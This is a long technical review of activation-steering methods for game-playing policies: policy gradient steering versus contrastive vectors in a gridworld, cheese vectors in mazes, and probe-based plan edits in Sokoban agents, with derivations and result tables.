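The odds of "up" against "down" rise about fivefold on both the start square, where they go from 0.42 : 0.54 to 0.73 : 0.19, and the top right square. Applying the whole change from the start square to the old probabilities on the top right square gives 0.20 for "up", 0.05 for "right" and 0.75 for "down", almost exactly the measured values. The same calculation works fairly well on the bottom right square and less well in the top middle, where it predicts a fall in "up" to 0.07 and the measured value is 0.11.

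The vector may therefore be largely a general push against "down", since "right" gains as well as "up". This is an inference from rounded averages. Poupart and colleagues do not test it, though they caution that a change in behaviour does not establish what a vector means inside the network. Their results with PGS on the second hidden layer alone make the inference more plausible. An edit to that layer can only add the same numbers to the scores on every square, as the formula above shows, and it still brought the upper route's share to 81%.

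A uniform push can change the route because the policy's choice is nearly even on only one square. Multiplying the odds by five changes a nearly even choice a lot and a nearly certain one only a little. The action KL is about 0.31 on the start square, 0.12 on the top right square and below 0.06 everywhere else. Judged by the counts, this is still redirection, because many more trips take the upper route and the average trip grows by less than one move. But the same push would not work on a task where the wanted route requires "up" at one fork and "down" at the next.

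The answer-token biases mentioned earlier cause a similar problem in language models. A vector that makes the answer "A" more likely will seem to promote whatever behaviour is listed under A, much as a push upwards seems to promote the upper route.

Flipping the grid could separate the two explanations. Suppose that one route is red and the other blue, that the agent can see the colours, and that it trains on both the original grid, where the red route is on top, and an upside-down copy, where the red route is at the bottom. An experimenter would fit a vector for the red route on the original grid and test it on the flipped one. There, a preference for the red route would send the agent down, while a push upwards would send it along the blue route. An edit to the last hidden layer must fail this test because it changes the odds of "up" against "down" by the same factor in both layouts, but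 an edit to an earlier layer could pass.

Rotating the grid 90 degrees, so that the start is at the top and the goal is at the bottom, would provide a further check. The routes would then begin with "left" and "right", and both would need two moves down. Steering against "down" would slow the agent on both routes without favouring either.

### Failures, seeds and replication

Poupart and colleagues state in their protocol that they report unsuccessful trips, but none of their gridworld tables gives a failure rate. The unsteered shares of 43% and 57% add up to 100%, so either the policy never failed or the shares count only successful trips, which is the measure that made Edit A look good. For PGS, the probabilities on each square make frequent failure unlikely. The steered agent has at least a 75% chance of making a useful move everywhere on the grid, and even if every square were as bad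 as the top right one, only about 0.4% of episodes would need more than ten moves. This calculation uses the average over seeds, so it could mask a single bad seed. The same check isn't possible for CAA or K-Steer. When the CAA edit was meant to favour the lower route, that route's share fell from 57% to 52%, and the other five points could be upper-route trips or failures.

The five seeds seem to vary only the fitting. Poupart and colleagues refer to one trained policy, and the spread in the unsteered row (6 points in the route share and 0.07 in the number of moves) is about what a single policy would produce by chance over some 70 test episodes per seed. If all five seeds used the same policy, the result comes from one network with 484 parameters in one grid of eight squares.

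That network was also easy to redirect because it already took both routes often. If a policy went up on only one trip in 1,000, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that to about five in 1,000. The experiment does not show whether PGS could redirect such a one-sided policy without a much stronger push, which would cause more trouble on the top right square.

The inventors of PGS ran this comparison and adapted the rival methods to the task themselves. They tried PGS on six combinations of layers and kept the best, but used only the second hidden layer for CAA, K-Steer and COAST. The choice of layers accounts for only about five points of the PGS result, far less than its lead over CAA, but nobody has shown how well CAA would perform on the first hidden layer.

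The network is small enough that an independent group could repeat the whole experiment with little compute. The preprint lists folders of code and configuration files but doesn't give their location, and there appears to be no public repository, revised version or replication as of early October 2026.

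## Why comparing successful trajectories can miss the choice

CAA and K-Steer barely changed the agent's route in the gridworld test, while PGS moved most trips to whichever route it favoured. Poupart and colleagues trace the difference to the point at which the activations of the two kinds of trip begin to differ. Their argument has five steps:

1. A feed-forward policy's activations depend only on the current observation.
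2. The upper and lower routes branch from the same observation, the start square.
3. The activations there are therefore the same for both kinds of trip, and the difference between them is zero.
4. A difference averaged over whole trips can be larger than zero, but all of it comes from squares that the agent reaches after choosing.
5. The resulting vector reflects where each route leads, so it need not control which route the agent takes.

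If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at the start square on upper and lower trips, the contrast there is

v = h⁺ − h⁻ = h − h = 0

More trips do not help, because the average of many identical lists of numbers is the same list.

K-Steer has the same problem, although it uses a classifier instead of subtraction. The classifier's training data pairs the same start-square activations with the label "upper" in some examples and "lower" in others, so the classifier can learn only how common each label is there. K-Steer still computes an edit for the start square, but the direction of that edit depends on what the classifier learned from other squares.

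### When the activations differ before the choice

The argument assumes a network without memory and a branching observation that is exactly the same on every trip. Many policies do not meet these conditions.

Memory helps this comparison only if the trips already differ before the fork, since identical histories produce identical hidden states. If chance decides the route at the fork, nothing in the network's memory predicts it. But if the network chose a route earlier, perhaps because of something it observed, a comparison at the fork could detect that choice. Networks with memory that play the puzzle game Sokoban are candidates for this kind of comparison.

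A feed-forward network can also receive some history through its input. Poupart and colleagues use a chess network whose input has 112 eight-by-eight planes of numbers, 104 of which can hold the last eight positions. Two games that reach the same position by different moves can therefore produce different activations.

Observations may also differ slightly at the fork, as they do for a robot that acts on camera images. If those small differences determine which way the robot goes, comparing the two sets of activations can reveal what the policy responds to. If the choice is random instead, the difference between the average activations shrinks towards zero as the number of trips grows.

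In language models, the contrast often includes the choice itself. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) appends a complete answer to each prompt and reads the activations at the answer's position, after the choice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* instead reads the activations just before the answer and adds the vector at the same position. Contrastive vectors can work well in these models. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a CAA vector against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it had a larger average effect than any of 320 random directions with a KL of about 0.1. The weakness Poupart and colleagues describe therefore does not apply to contrastive steering in general.

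### What the averaged vector does at the fork

Even in the grid, the argument does not prove that CAA fails. The vector comes from later squares, but the edit adds it on every square, including the start, where it could help, harm or have almost no effect.

The published action probabilities make it possible to estimate which. On every square, CAA adds the same numbers, αWv, to the action scores, where W stands for the final weights. Because v is the difference between two average activations, Wv is the difference between the average scores on upper trips and those on lower trips. On any square, the score for "up" minus the score for "down" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the unsteered policy, these logarithms are:

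| Move | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start square) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| 4 | −2.92 | 2.53 |
| Average | 0.10 | 1.09 |

At a strength of 1, the CAA vector for the upper route would therefore change the balance of "up" against "down" by 0.10 − 1.09 = −0.99 on every square, so the vector meant to send the agent up would push it down. Most of this effect comes from the last move, because the upper route ends with a step down and the lower route with a step up.

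The measured results fit this estimate. At the 20-episode strength of 0.11, the vector should reduce the upper route's share from 43% to about 40%, and the reversed vector should reduce the lower route's share from 57% to about 54%. Poupart and colleagues measured 41% and 52%. At the two-trip strength of 0.07, the estimates are 41% and 55%, and they measured 40% and 55%. All four shares moved in the wrong direction by roughly the expected amount, although each change is smaller than the spread between seeds. The estimate also explains why validation selected such small strengths, since a larger one would have made the result worse.

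These figures rely on rounded probabilities, and their size assumes that Poupart and colleagues did not rescale the CAA vector. The sign is more certain, because the push is still towards "down" when every rounded probability takes its least favourable value.

Subtracting the vector should then send the agent up. At an average action KL of 0.1, the same calculation gives the upper route a share of nearly 80%, about as much as PGS achieves. The calculation ignores "left", whose probability rounds to zero everywhere. Poupart and colleagues do not report a test of subtracting the vector. If the estimate is right, the CAA vector influences the choice at the start square, but the moves that happen to come later on each route determine the direction of that influence.

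Ordinary CAA could therefore succeed on another map. Suppose one exit is three squares above the start and another is three squares below it. Every move on the upper route is then "up", so the averaged difference would favour "up" at the fork as well. This success would depend on the shape of the map, but an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the vector represented a route.

### Deriving policy gradient steering

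PGS starts with the actions that the agent took. Suppose we add the same small offset v to the activations h at every step. The aim is to find the change in v that most increases the expected behavioural return. In the grid, this return is +1 for a success by the upper route and −1 for a success by the lower one.

The probability of a whole trip is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on v. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. At v = 0, this gives

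∇_v E[G] = E[ G × Σ_t ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t) ]

The gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) contains one number per activation, which measures how quickly the log-probability of action a would rise if that activation increased. The vector v shifts towards making an action more likely if the action led to a high return, and away from it if the return was low.

Two refinements reduce the noise in this estimate. A move cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return from that move onwards, G_t, can replace the return of the whole trip. One can also subtract a baseline b(o_t), a guess at the return that does not depend on the action. The baseline leaves the average unchanged because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one must lower others, and the gradients weighted by those probabilities cancel. Averaging over the steps in the data then gives the vector:

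v_PGS = average of [ ρ_t × (G_t − b(o_t)) × ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t) ]

The factor ρ_t equals 1 when the trips come from the policy being steered. If another policy produced them, ρ_t is the action's probability under the policy being steered, before steering, divided by its probability under the other policy. Poupart and colleagues call this an approximation, because it corrects for how often each action occurs on a square but not for how often the other policy visits that square.

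This is the standard policy gradient from reinforcement learning, but taken with respect to activations instead of weights. PGS averages these gradients into one vector and, like CAA, adds it on every square.

A layer with two activations shows why PGS does not cancel at the fork. The first activation is the score for "up" and the second is the score for "down", so the weights are w_up = (1, 0) and w_down = (0, 1). At the start square, h = (1, 1.28), so the softmax gives "up" a probability of 0.43. CAA subtracts (1, 1.28) from itself and gets (0, 0).

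For a softmax policy of this kind, the gradient for an action is that action's weights minus the average of all the actions' weights, with each action counting in proportion to its probability:

up: (1, 0) − (0.43, 0.57) = (0.57, −0.57)
down: (0, 1) − (0.43, 0.57) = (−0.43, 0.43)

With one trip by each route and returns of +1 and −1, the average is

v = ½ × [ (0.57, −0.57) − (−0.43, 0.43) ] = (0.5, −0.5)

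The activations were identical, but the actions and their gradients differed. Adding v raises the score for "up" and lowers the score for "down".

Later moves still enter the PGS average, since every move on an upper trip leads to a return of +1. But they have little weight, because the gradient is small for an action that the policy was already almost certain to take. Applying the formula to the published probabilities, with one trip by each route, gives a contribution of 2.00 from the start square to the gradient for "up" relative to "down", and −0.38 from the six later moves together. The later moves favour "down", as they do in CAA, but in PGS the start square outweighs them, whereas CAA gives it no weight.

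PGS needs examples of both routes. If every trip in the data took the lower route, all the returns would be −1. Subtracting their average, as Poupart and colleagues do, would leave zero, so there would be no vector. If a policy almost never takes the upper route, someone would have to supply a demonstration of it.

### Choosing the strength

The direction v does not determine how far to push. PGS sets the strength from a limit ε on the action KL. The KL is zero at α = 0 and can never be negative, so its slope there is zero. For small edits, the leading term is therefore proportional to α²:

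KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

Setting this equal to ε gives the formula from the earlier section, α = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

The Fisher matrix F is the average outer product of the gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) with itself, taken over observations and the actions that the policy would take. For a direction v, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the actions' log-probabilities change as the activations move along v. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) equivalently describes the leading term of the KL as half the variance of the changes in the scores, with each action weighted by its original probability. If a vector raises all the scores equally, this variance is zero and the policy doesn't change.

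In the two-activation example, v raises the score for "up" by 0.5 and lowers the score for "down" by 0.5. The variance is 0.43 × 0.57 × 1² = 0.245. A KL budget of 0.1 gives

α = √(0.2 / 0.245) ≈ 0.90

The edit changes the activations from (1, 1.28) to (1.45, 0.83), which gives "up" a probability of 0.65. The exact KL is 0.101, very close to the approximation. At α = 1.8, the activations become (1.90, 0.38) and the probability of "up" rises to 0.82. The exact KL is then 0.38, and the approximation is 0.40.

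A limit of 0.1 at the start square would therefore be too low to allow the route shift that Poupart and colleagues report. But they average F over all the observations in the data. If the edit affected only the start square, the average vᵀFv over a trip's four decisions would be a quarter of 0.245, or 0.061, and the same limit would allow a strength of 1.8.

The approximation becomes less accurate as the edit grows. In the example, it gives a KL of 3.1 at α = 5, but the exact value is 2.0. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that the approximation can be too high or too low for large edits. In the gridworld, Poupart and colleagues found that the KL for PGS stayed close to the budget on held-out episodes.

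Equal KL makes two edits comparable in size, but their effects on a particular behaviour can still differ. Luo and colleagues write the expected change in a behaviour score s at a KL of κ as

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

In the grid, the score s could be the probability of taking the upper route. If two vectors have the same KL, the one that lines up better with ∇s, the direction in which s rises fastest, has the larger effect on s.

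### Results at equal KL

Poupart and colleagues used this calibration to compare PGS with fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT, which also learn from the behavioural return. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to each of the network's weight matrices, so it has fewer numbers to learn than fine-tuning. ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns an edit to the activations whose size depends on those activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both LoRA and the main version of ReFT.

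| Method | Stored numbers | Gradient updates | Upper route | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 66 | 3 | 77% ± 7 | 0.097 ± 0.006 |
| LoRA | 76 | 3 | 75% ± 7 | 0.138 ± 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 3 | 83% ± 3 | 0.091 ± 0.002 |
| PGS | 32 | 1 | 80% ± 4 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |

All four methods redirected the agent, and Poupart and colleagues report comparable path lengths. Fine-tuning had the largest effect and slightly lower KL divergence than the others. With five seeds, the three-point gaps between fine-tuning, PGS and ReFT are too small to rank them. PGS stores fewer than half as many numbers as ReFT and needs one update instead of three.

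LoRA exceeded the budget because one of its five fitted directions had a vᵀFv close to zero. The formula for α divides by vᵀFv, so a value near zero makes the strength very large. Checking the actual KL before using the edit would catch this.

The comparison leaves out CAA, K-Steer and COAST, whose failure it would help to explain. In the main route tables, Poupart and colleagues chose strengths by validation, and the resulting edits probably differed greatly in size. PGS had a KL of about 0.107 at its chosen strength, while CAA's KL, estimated from the action probabilities, was below 0.001. Testing CAA at a KL of 0.1, in both directions, would show whether the vector pushes the wrong way.

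### Layers, data and updates

The PGS vector had nearly the same results in the first and second hidden layers, although Poupart and colleagues describe the first as more effective. Both layers reached 81% when the edit came after the step that replaces negative values with zero. When the edit came before that step, the first layer reached 78% and the second 79%. Editing both layers together reached 86% after the step and 85% before it.

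Neither PGS nor fine-tuning improved steadily with more episodes. Fine-tuning reached only 70% with 8 episodes and 74% with 32, the two counts where PGS did worst, compared with 91% with 16 and 92% with 20. Since both methods dipped at the same counts, the particular episodes in those batches may have mattered more than their number. The methods diverged at 64 episodes, where PGS reached 85% and fine-tuning 73%.

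Repeated updates on the same data made little difference to PGS. Its share stayed at 86% for one to five updates and was 85% after ten. Fine-tuning's share rose from 87% after one update to 92% after three, then fell back to 87%. The choice of baseline also had little effect on PGS, which reached 82% with raw returns or after subtracting the average return, and 81% with a baseline fitted to the observations.

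A four-point gap between two layers or two batch sizes could easily be noise. PGS reached 82% in the main comparison with 20 episodes but 86% in several of the tests above, in what appears to be the same setting. Fine-tuning reached 86% in one and 92% in the other.

### Is PGS a one-step fine-tune?

One objection to PGS is that it is only a form of fine-tuning. Adding a constant to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing a bias, and PGS finds the constant by following the gradient of a reward. With a single update, it is one step of reinforcement learning on the bias terms, with all other weights frozen. Its success would then be weak evidence about steering as most researchers understand it, which means finding a direction that represents a behaviour and pushing the activations along it.

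The mathematics supports this objection. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering, LoRA and fine-tuning as versions of the same operation. In the gridworld, adding an offset at both hidden layers before the step that sets negative values to zero is exactly equivalent to changing those layers' 32 biases. PGS reached 85% this way. Adding an offset only after the second hidden layer, which reached 81%, is equivalent to changing the biases of the four action scores.

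The match is less exact in transformers. Wu and colleagues compare steering vectors with BitFit, a method that fine-tunes only biases. A transformer layer adds its output to a copy of its input. BitFit usually changes a bias before this addition, while steering usually adds a vector after it, so the gradients differ. The gridworld policy has no such addition, and this difference therefore does not weaken the objection there.

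Earlier results also make PGS's success less surprising. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one constant vector per layer on mathematics problems, with the original weights frozen. On a set of school-level problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% after training all the weights. The instruction-tuned version reached 87% with either method. Besides changing preferences, a constant offset can thus substantially raise task success when it is trained with a reward for success. Sinii and colleagues interpret the gains as coming from amplifying skills the models already had.

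A constant offset cannot do everything that fine-tuning can. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes the simplest form of LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. Such an edit could push the grid agent up at the start square and leave it alone in the top right corner. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from fine-tuning updates, and has to remove this dependence by choosing the constant vector that best fits the changes over a set of examples. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small edits to activations can approximate many small changes to weights, but those edits may depend on the input, so the result does not imply that a fixed vector can replace fine-tuning.

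Poupart and colleagues place PGS in a "middle ground" between activation steering and fine-tuning. It produces a small vector that one can scale or remove while the policy runs, as CAA does, but finds that vector by optimising a behavioural objective, as fine-tuning does. They describe the advantage of PGS as operational, chiefly because it needs a single gradient estimate and little storage, and do not claim to have discovered the link between gradients and such vectors.

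PGS shows that a fixed edit to the activations can redirect a frozen policy on this grid, and the objection doesn't weaken that result, because how the edit was found is irrelevant to whether it works. The objection does matter to whether the policy contains a representation of "the upper route" that one can find and use. PGS provides almost no evidence of such a representation, because changing four output biases alone produces most of the effect.

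## Changing the goal or the plan in mazes and Sokoban

PGS computes its vector from rewards, so nobody has to know what the network represents. In earlier experiments on game-playing agents, researchers instead looked for activations that tracked where an agent was heading, then edited them to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

Steering in trained game policies largely began with the maze experiments of Mini and colleagues. Another group had already stopped a different game agent from detecting objects on its screen, but they needed optimisation to find their edits, while Mini and colleagues designed theirs by hand.

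### An agent with two destinations

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze from above and has no memory. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always put somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right.

In those mazes, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese were almost the same behaviour, so training did little to distinguish them. The two behaviours differ when the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the point where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. When it didn't, it often went to the corner, and sometimes it reached neither.

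Three distances correctly predicted the policy's choice in 82.4% of mazes: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. The last is odd, because discounting depends only on the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. But leaving it out only lowered accuracy to 81.7%.

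### Editing one activation in 32,768

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that eleven of these channels have high values where the cheese is. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced the activations in all eleven with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when its cheese was somewhere else.

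They then set a single activation in channel 55, one of the eleven, to 5.5 at the point on the map where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they took the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

path probability = [ π(a₁ | o₁) × π(a₂ | o₂) × … × π(aₙ | oₙ) ]^(1/n)

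If an agent's probabilities of making each move on a four-move path are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their geometric mean is 0.78, although the agent follows the whole path only 36% of the time. On 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, this score averaged 0.647 over all target squares when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. An agent choosing among its five actions at random would score 0.2.

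These averages are probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the path without deviating 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. The chance of arriving is higher, because an agent that strays and comes back still arrives.

The averages also combine very different results for different squares. The further a target lay from the agent's usual path to the top right corner, the less often the edit worked, though it raised the path probability at every distance. In a comment on the first write-up, one of the experimenters guessed that an edit of about eleven activations would succeed around half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right, but had not calculated these rates.

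Editing eleven channels worked better than editing one, even though the edit was smaller. Mini and colleagues set each of the eleven activations to 1.0, which gives an overall length of 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the single edit. Strengthening the single edit did not close the gap. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably tracks the cheese through other channels too.

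### The cheese and top-right vectors

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors for the same layer. To make the cheese vector, they ran the network on the starting position twice, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference in activations. They then subtracted this vector at every step of the trip. At the starting square, the result is exactly what the network would compute if there were no cheese:

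h_cheese − (h_cheese − h_no cheese) = h_no cheese

Once the agent moves, the activations change and the two terms no longer cancel exactly, so only an experiment could show the effect on the rest of the trip. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

This contrastive vector comes from a network without memory, the combination that failed in the gridworld. Here the vector doesn't cancel at the fork, because it is computed from two different pictures.

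For the top-right vector, they altered a maze so that a path led into the top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (One formula in the paper reverses the two terms, but its appendix gives this order.) Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. In an example maze, adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined the two effects.

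Neither vector passes the two-direction test that Poupart and colleagues apply to their own method. A ceiling effect could explain part of the failure, since an agent that is already almost certain to turn towards the cheese can't become much more likely to do so. But the agent missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, so a vector that strengthened cheese-seeking should have had a visible effect in some of them.

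The direction of the cheese vector matters. Adding the vector redirected the policy, but when Mini and colleagues added random numbers of similar size instead, the policy became somewhat incoherent, which counts here as disruption.

### A change of goal

The cheese vector changed the agent's goal. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. An agent heading for the cheese has no other good route, so the experiments cannot show whether an edit would change the route while the goal stays the same.

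Unlike a change of route in the grid, a change of goal also reduces the agent's reward. A steered agent that walks past the cheese to the corner misses the reward of 10, however well it navigates. In the training mazes, the cheese and the corner were close together, so training hardly distinguished between going to one and going to the other. The edit switches the agent between these two behaviours, and reward is lost only because the test mazes place the cheese and the corner farther apart.

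The main evidence that the steered agent still navigates competently is maps of its action probabilities in individual mazes, which show it following the corridors. The main statistic for the two vectors is the probability of each turn at the decision square. Like the first move in the grid, it doesn't measure how often the agent gets lost afterwards. Counting how many trips reach the cheese, the corner or neither would measure that.

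### Perception or value

Mini and colleagues first published the work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where they described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter thought it at least as likely that the channel encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, the network's record of its location should change.

One experimenter replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards a target, including its record of the target's location. Another added that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they may not be just copies of one map. The commenter also worried that giving a more capable agent false beliefs would not reliably control it if it made complicated plans. The first experimenter agreed that this kind of retargeting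 was probably impractical for such an agent.

The perceptual reading explains why subtracting the cheese vector works but adding it doesn't. Subtracting it hides the cheese, but adding it only signals cheese that the network has already detected. The same reading could explain the top-right vector. Adding that vector would make the network detect an open path into the corner, but subtracting it would do little because there is usually no such path to hide.

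The vector's dependence on location is the best evidence that it hides the cheese rather than reducing its value. Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first maze. A vector that reduced the value of cheese should work wherever the cheese is. They also compared steered agents with unsteered agents in the same mazes without cheese. The two behaved identically in some mazes but differently in a few, so hiding the cheese explains most of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

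A maze with two pieces of cheese would give a sharper test. If the vector hides cheese at one location, the agent should still go to the other piece, but if it lowers the value of cheese, the agent should no longer seek either piece. Because the network was trained with one piece, we would first need to check that the unsteered agent handles such mazes sensibly.

Another commenter proposed comparing layers to find where the network starts to plan its moves. Subtracting the cheese vector from the input picture erases the cheese, so the subtraction should also work at every layer that is still decoding the picture, and stop working where planning begins. The experimenters had tried other layers, and one of them remembered clear results only at the layer they used. That does not fit the prediction well, but it is a recollection without figures.

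Which reading is right may not matter to someone who only wants to redirect an agent in familiar mazes. But the perceptual reading suggests a way to change routes. In a maze with loops, one could subtract the activations with a corridor open from those with it blocked, then add the difference so that the agent takes the other route. This would not work in the three-by-three grid if the agent observes only its own position, as seems likely, because its observation would not include a corridor to block.

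### Longer routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied agents that use a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a network with three layers that all run three times before each move. Unlike the maze network, it has a memory that stores lists of numbers for each square of the board and carries over from one move to the next.

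Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this memory with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and another the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can also predict that this will never happen. Probes that used the memory were much more accurate than probes that used only the picture of the board, so the network had computed information about its future moves that is not easy to read from the board.

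For each answer k, a probe has a list of weights w_k, one for each of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square. Its score for that answer is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. To make the network represent the answer more strongly at one square, Bush and colleagues add the weights to the stored numbers g:

g′ = g + w_k

This is a steering vector that acts on chosen squares of the board instead of the whole layer.

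The tests used hand-made levels that each have a short and a long solution, and the agent normally takes the short one. In one set, the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and in the other, it can push one of the boxes a short or a long way to a target. Each set has 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 originals.

At every step, the edit adds the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. It also adds a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent has made that move. Bush and colleagues count a success only if the agent solves the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar length from untrained, randomly initialised probes. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes of each kind, with standard deviations.

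| Layer edited | Long walk, trained vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, trained vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

These rates count failed attempts against the edit, so they avoid the selection problem that made Edit A look good in the earlier example. In the third layer, the edit sent the agent the long way in nearly every walking level, and the agent still solved the puzzle. The rates do not show whether the remaining episodes, which make up 44% of the total for box pushes in the first layer, ended in short solutions or in failure.

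The random vectors did better than one might expect, with a mean success rate of 27.8%. For five vectors, that mean and a standard deviation of 37.9 imply that at least one vector succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Any strong disturbance on the squares of the short route may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it. If so, part of the effect comes from the location of the edit rather than from what the vector represents. The control for box pushes in the third layer shows a much clearer difference, at 4.1% against 80.6%.

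Because the levels are rotated, the same "never" vector has to work on routes that run in any direction. This rules out a general push towards or away from one move, the explanation that seemed likely for PGS in the gridworld.

In these levels, unlike in the grid, one solution is better than the other. In the version of the game used in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer solution earns less. If a similar penalty applied to the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, their edit overcame a preference that training had rewarded, which should be harder than changing a choice between equally rewarded solutions.

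### Two equally good paths

Taufeeque and colleagues tested a tie in one hand-made level, where a single box stands next to its target and the agent can reach the box by two equally good paths. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, came back to the start and went left. At a penalty of 0.1 per move, the six wasted moves reduced its reward by 0.6.

They then used a probe for the agent's direction to edit the memory on the first step only. The agent took the path they had chosen, whichever side it was on, and did not turn back. This steering also made the trip shorter, whereas the edits in the gridworld made trips slightly longer.

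This example covers only one level and has no success rate, and the detour may not have been indecision. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent often walks in circles early in a level, apparently to give the network more time to compute. Making it wait six steps first removed about 75% of the early circling. If the unsteered agent also stopped doubling back after a wait, the edit might have helped by replacing computation the network had not yet finished.

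Taufeeque and colleagues report that when they impose a plan that is worse than the alternative, the agent usually returns to the better one after the edits stop. In a nearly empty level, they edited the box plan to guide the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped, the agent found a shorter path and took it. One edit can therefore be enough to settle a tie, but keeping the agent on a worse route usually takes repeated edits. Bush and colleagues applied their "never" vectors at every step.

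The method that Taufeeque and colleagues used for these edits is more precise than adding a fixed vector. It raises a probe's score to a chosen level α with the smallest possible change to the activations:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's list of weights and h·p is its current score. If α is 30 and the score for "left" is 4, the edit adds just enough of p to raise the score by 26. If the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing. The method also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

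On a standard set of difficult levels, changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49.3% of cases, while changing the planned direction of the agent did so in only 7.1%. The agent seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box, so Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. By this more generous measure, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%.

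The 7.1% is far below the rates above 90% for walking routes in the hand-made levels, but the first figure measures how often a single action followed the edit, and the others measure how often the agent completed a whole route. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the agent's own path is secondary to the plan for the boxes. When there are boxes to push, the next push determines where the agent has to stand, so an edit to its path contradicts the rest of the plan. In the hand-made walking levels, the plan for the boxes leaves the choice of path open.

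None of the figures for difficult levels measures whether the agent still solved the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that high values of α can lead to random actions. They also think their edits sometimes make the network malfunction, because an edit changes the plan on one square while the activations for other squares still contain the old plan.

### What the plan gives an edit to act on

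In the gridworld, nothing in the network distinguishes an upper trip from a lower one before the first move. The Sokoban network, however, represents much of its route in advance. The box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When an experimenter sorts the network's activations at the fork by what the agent later does, the two groups already differ, and the difference reflects something that affects the choice.

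The memory lets the network improve its plan over several steps and keep an edited plan after the edit has stopped. But a network can represent a plan without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a feed-forward network on Sokoban, and a probe predicted its future box moves about as well as in the network with memory (F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of 84.5% and 86.4%, though on different levels). The feed-forward network works out the whole plan again at every step, so an edit to the plan would probably have to be repeated each time.

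A plan in a feed-forward network is consistent with the branching argument, which applies to trips that start from the same board. The probe works because it learns from thousands of different boards. The best plan goes left on some and right on others, so the network has to represent the difference. The grid agent encountered only one board, so it never had to represent "the upper route" as something that could be true or false.

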